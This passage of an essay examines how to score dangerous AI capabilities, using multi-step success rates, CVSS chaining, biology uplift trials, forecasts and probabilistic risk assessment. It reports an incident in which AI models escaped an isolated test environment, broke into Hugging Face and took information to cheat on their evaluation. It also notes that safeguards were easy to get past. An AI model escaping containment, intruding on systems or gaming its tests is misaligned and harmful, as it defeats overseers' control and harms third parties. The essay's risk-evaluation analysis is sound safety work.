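| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 |

A has the higher score. But if the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the project is the product of the three success rates, so B is about 1.5 times as likely to finish. A usually fails at step 3, and being good at the other steps doesn't make up for that.

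Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. B ranks above A only if step 3 has more weight than steps 1 and 2 combined. A third model with A's success rates in reverse order would usually fail at step 1 and have the same 0.081 chance of finishing. B would rank above that model only if step 1 had more weight than steps 2 and 3 combined. These two conditions can't both hold, so no set of weights puts B above both models.

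The right order also depends on the attacker. An attacker who can already do step 3 needs help only with the first two, and has an 81% chance of success with A but only 25% with B. An attacker with access to both models could use A for steps 1 and 2 and B for step 3, which gives a 40.5% chance of success, more than three times the chance with B alone.

Biosecurity researchers have worried about such combinations for some time. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) lists AI developments that might lower each of the obstacles identified in the 2018 biodefence study. These include language models that help with laboratory problems, models trained on genetic data, and robotic laboratories. At the time, no study had assessed how much the risk grows when someone uses several of these together.

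The multiplication assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, which may be false. Model A can't finish more than 10% of projects, because it fails step 3 in the other 90%. Model B could finish anywhere from none to 50%, depending on how often its successes at different steps occur in the same project. Evaluators can measure the actual completion rate only by having the model attempt whole projects. This is a serious objection to adding up scores for separate steps, but evaluators can avoid it by giving each whole project one success rate and one weight.

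### Chained software flaws

Security analysts have the same problem when an attacker uses one flaw to reach another. Suppose one flaw, scored 5.3 under CVSS 3.1, lets anyone on the internet into an ordinary user account on a clinic's server, where there is little to see. A second flaw, scored 5.5, lets anyone with an ordinary account read every patient record on the server. Both scores are Medium, but together the flaws let anyone on the internet read every record, which would score 7.5, a High.

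Neither adding nor averaging 5.3 and 5.5 gives 7.5. The sum, 10.8, exceeds the scale's maximum of 10, and the average, 5.4, is lower than the second score. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* addresses this in a section on chaining. CVSS rates flaws one at a time, but an analyst may also score a chain by combining the ease of exploiting the first flaw with the damage done by the last. FIRST's guide to version 4.0 also has a section on chaining.

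This works well once somebody has noticed the chain. But a company with 100 known flaws has 9,900 ordered pairs to consider, and the guidance doesn't show which pairs connect. An evaluator with a long list of AI capabilities has the same problem, and a person or another model might also supply a missing step.

### Checking a score without any catastrophes

FIRST trained EPSS, its forecast of which software flaws attackers will exploit, on many observed attacks. There is no comparable record of AI-caused catastrophes, so nobody can check whether a task with a weight of 1,000 leads to more harm than one with a weight of 100.

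The comparison is weaker for likelihood than for severity. An epidemic kills the same number of people whether or not its makers had help from an AI model, so past epidemics, industrial accidents and cyberattacks can help experts judge how bad each outcome would be. But they can't show how much AI changes the chance of each outcome. Researchers have only partial evidence of that, from controlled trials of uplift, simulated attacks and records of real incidents.

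### The 2025 laboratory trial

The most informative trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory study that Musheno cites as finding no significant effect. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access alone, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off.

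Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
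|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the low rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

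Other results suggest the models helped a little. The AI group finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The difference on the cell task was statistically significant only among people with good attendance, which is weaker evidence because leaving out the others partly undoes the random assignment. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

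Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is reasonable if "large" means well above 2.6-fold and the claim covers only novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

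*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) questions the popular explanation that novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill. It examines the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right DNA pieces because their requests included them, but many then used the wrong pieces. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 people completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general, but bad advice from the models clearly held some people back.

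Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. No published randomised laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. Part of the reason is that trials take time. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February. In a METR post (2026), someone who worked on the trial argues that in-depth studies are necessary but often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

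### What an uplift trial can validate

An uplift trial tests whether a model's good answers give a particular group of people practical ability, and the gap between the answers and that ability can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Both studies used several of the same mid-2025 models, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models.

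A trial can't show how much harm an increase in skill would cause, so researchers have asked forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a weight that rises in proportion to uplift would exaggerate the danger. But forecasters in the same project had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, far above the trial's results, so their view of outbreaks deserves some caution.

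### Simulated attacks and real incidents

A simulated attack can show whether a model, or a person using one, can put the steps together. Simulation suits cybersecurity well because a practice network can closely resemble a real one. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

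In biology, researchers usually stop simulated attacks at the planning stage. Two small studies from 2023 and early 2024 had people pose as attackers, and neither found that AI significantly improved their plans. Models have improved so much since then that those studies are now mainly of historical interest. As Pannu and colleagues point out, an attacker with a good plan still needs equipment, practical skill and time. A simulation in any field also can't show how many people would attempt the attack, or how an alert defender would respond.

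Incidents provide evidence from real conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited an unknown flaw, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and took information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident is stronger evidence than any simulation could provide that models can carry out a chain of steps against a real company.

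But researchers can't estimate the rate of break-ins from one incident. They would also need to know how many similar tests passed without trouble and how many break-ins went unnoticed or undisclosed. Researchers studying laboratory infections have the same problem when nobody knows how many people worked with each microbe. The break-in is also weak evidence of how severe a much worse attack would be, because the models were targeting test solutions, not a hospital's equipment.

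None of these substitutes provides evidence nearly as good as the attack records behind EPSS. Trials and simulations can test whether people or models would succeed, and incidents can show that something is possible. Estimates of the overall chance of a catastrophe still depend heavily on judgement, so the shortage of outcomes is the hardest of the four differences to overcome.

### The same model with different scores

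A chemical's toxicity is stable, so although two rat studies may give different LD50s, both estimate the same property. A model's ability depends on the instructions, tools and time that people give it, so two careful tests can give different results without either being wrong.

An AI agent's measured performance can depend heavily on the prompt. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints revealed that the agents had relevant knowledge they hadn't used. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking about it, while a novice might not know what to ask. The score without hints therefore understates what a model can do for an expert, but may be about right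 for a novice.

Users can also make a model look worse. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can comment on photographs of an experiment. Using the models more didn't predict success at the cell task, so extra use may not help without better technique.

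The model may change too. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 28th day of the 39-day trial, and the AI group could use it from then on. Pannu and colleagues describe a model of genetic sequences whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained the publicly available model on such viruses. A score based on the original version would not have reflected the capabilities it could gain through retraining.

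Tests also become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer help distinguish models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. A task that every model completes adds the same amount to each model's score, however large the task's weight.

This difference is inconvenient, but evaluators can manage it by recording the date, tools, prompts and effort behind each result, and by testing a model both as a beginner would use it and with the best techniques they know. They should treat even the higher result as a minimum, because somebody may find a better technique later. The comparison with existing tools also needs a date, as Log4Shell showed.

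### Access, safeguards and defenders

Two models with the same score can lead to very different amounts of harm. One may be available only to vetted users, while anyone can download the other and remove its safeguards. Safeguards may also be ineffective. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous biological information from the models, although this figure is self-reported and the models date from 2025.

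Defenders can also change the outcome by using the same capability. If a model can find 100 flaws in a company's software and the company uses it to repair 90 before an attacker starts looking, the attacker has 10 left to find. If the attacker starts first, all 100 are still there, but the model's score is the same in both cases.

The evidence on that race is mixed. Systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced only 11 patches, according to CSIS, so finding flaws may still be easier than repairing them. After the break-in, however, Hugging Face reported using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Defenders have less scope for quick repairs in biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

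Chemical labels also leave out who will handle the product, so AI scores aren't unique in omitting context. But AI developers can change access and safeguards overnight, so a score that leaves these out can become misleading much faster than a chemical label.

### A hazard score as a first filter

Someone who favours a context-free score could reply that it only has to identify models that deserve closer study, not predict harm. A skull and crossbones on a label similarly prompts a warehouse worker to read the safety instructions. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar role for the computing power used to train a model. They call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, but it is easy to measure early, so regulators can use it as an initial filter. Capabilities are a better proxy, so a capability score should make a better filter, though it is available later and costs more to produce.

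I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but a filter has to satisfy its own test.

A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may get no further review. With a cut-off of 1.7 on the equal-weight score, the filter would send Model A for review but not Model B, although B is more likely to finish the harmful project. A safer filter would score models by their success on whole projects, test them with their safeguards off and set a low cut-off.

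People would also have to keep treating it as a filter, unlike the many organisations that rely on CVSS base scores alone.

### Estimating the whole path to harm

Probabilistic risk assessment tries to include what a capability score leaves out. Engineers use it for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, where they trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each sequence is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version for AI with roughly four stages:

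1. Assessors look for hazards systematically, considering a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to.
2. They trace paths from those features to harm in society, including effects that spread from one system to another.
3. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
4. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the model.

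This approach suits capabilities that combine, because it follows a whole path instead of adding up separate abilities. It can also include access, safeguards and defenders. Suppose there is a 1% to 10% chance that someone attempts a certain attack this year, a 1% to 10% chance that a model's help is enough, and a 10% to 100% chance that defenders fail to stop the attack. Multiplying these gives a chance of disaster between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Subtracting the result of the same calculation for an attacker without the model gives the risk that the model adds.

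Each of the three estimates spans a factor of ten, so their product spans a factor of a thousand. The true values are unlikely to all be at the extremes, but the calculation is still too imprecise to support fine distinctions between models. It does show which estimates matter, and a critic can challenge one of them without rejecting the rest.

AI also lacks much of what makes the method reliable elsewhere. Engineers can divide a power station into pumps and valves with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that modern AI can't easily be divided this way, and that a model may fail in ways nobody put in the diagram. The bands therefore rely largely on expert judgement, and a neat report card could make them look better founded than they are. But when something like the Hugging Face break-in happens, assessors can check the probability they gave each step and correct the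 estimates that were wrong.
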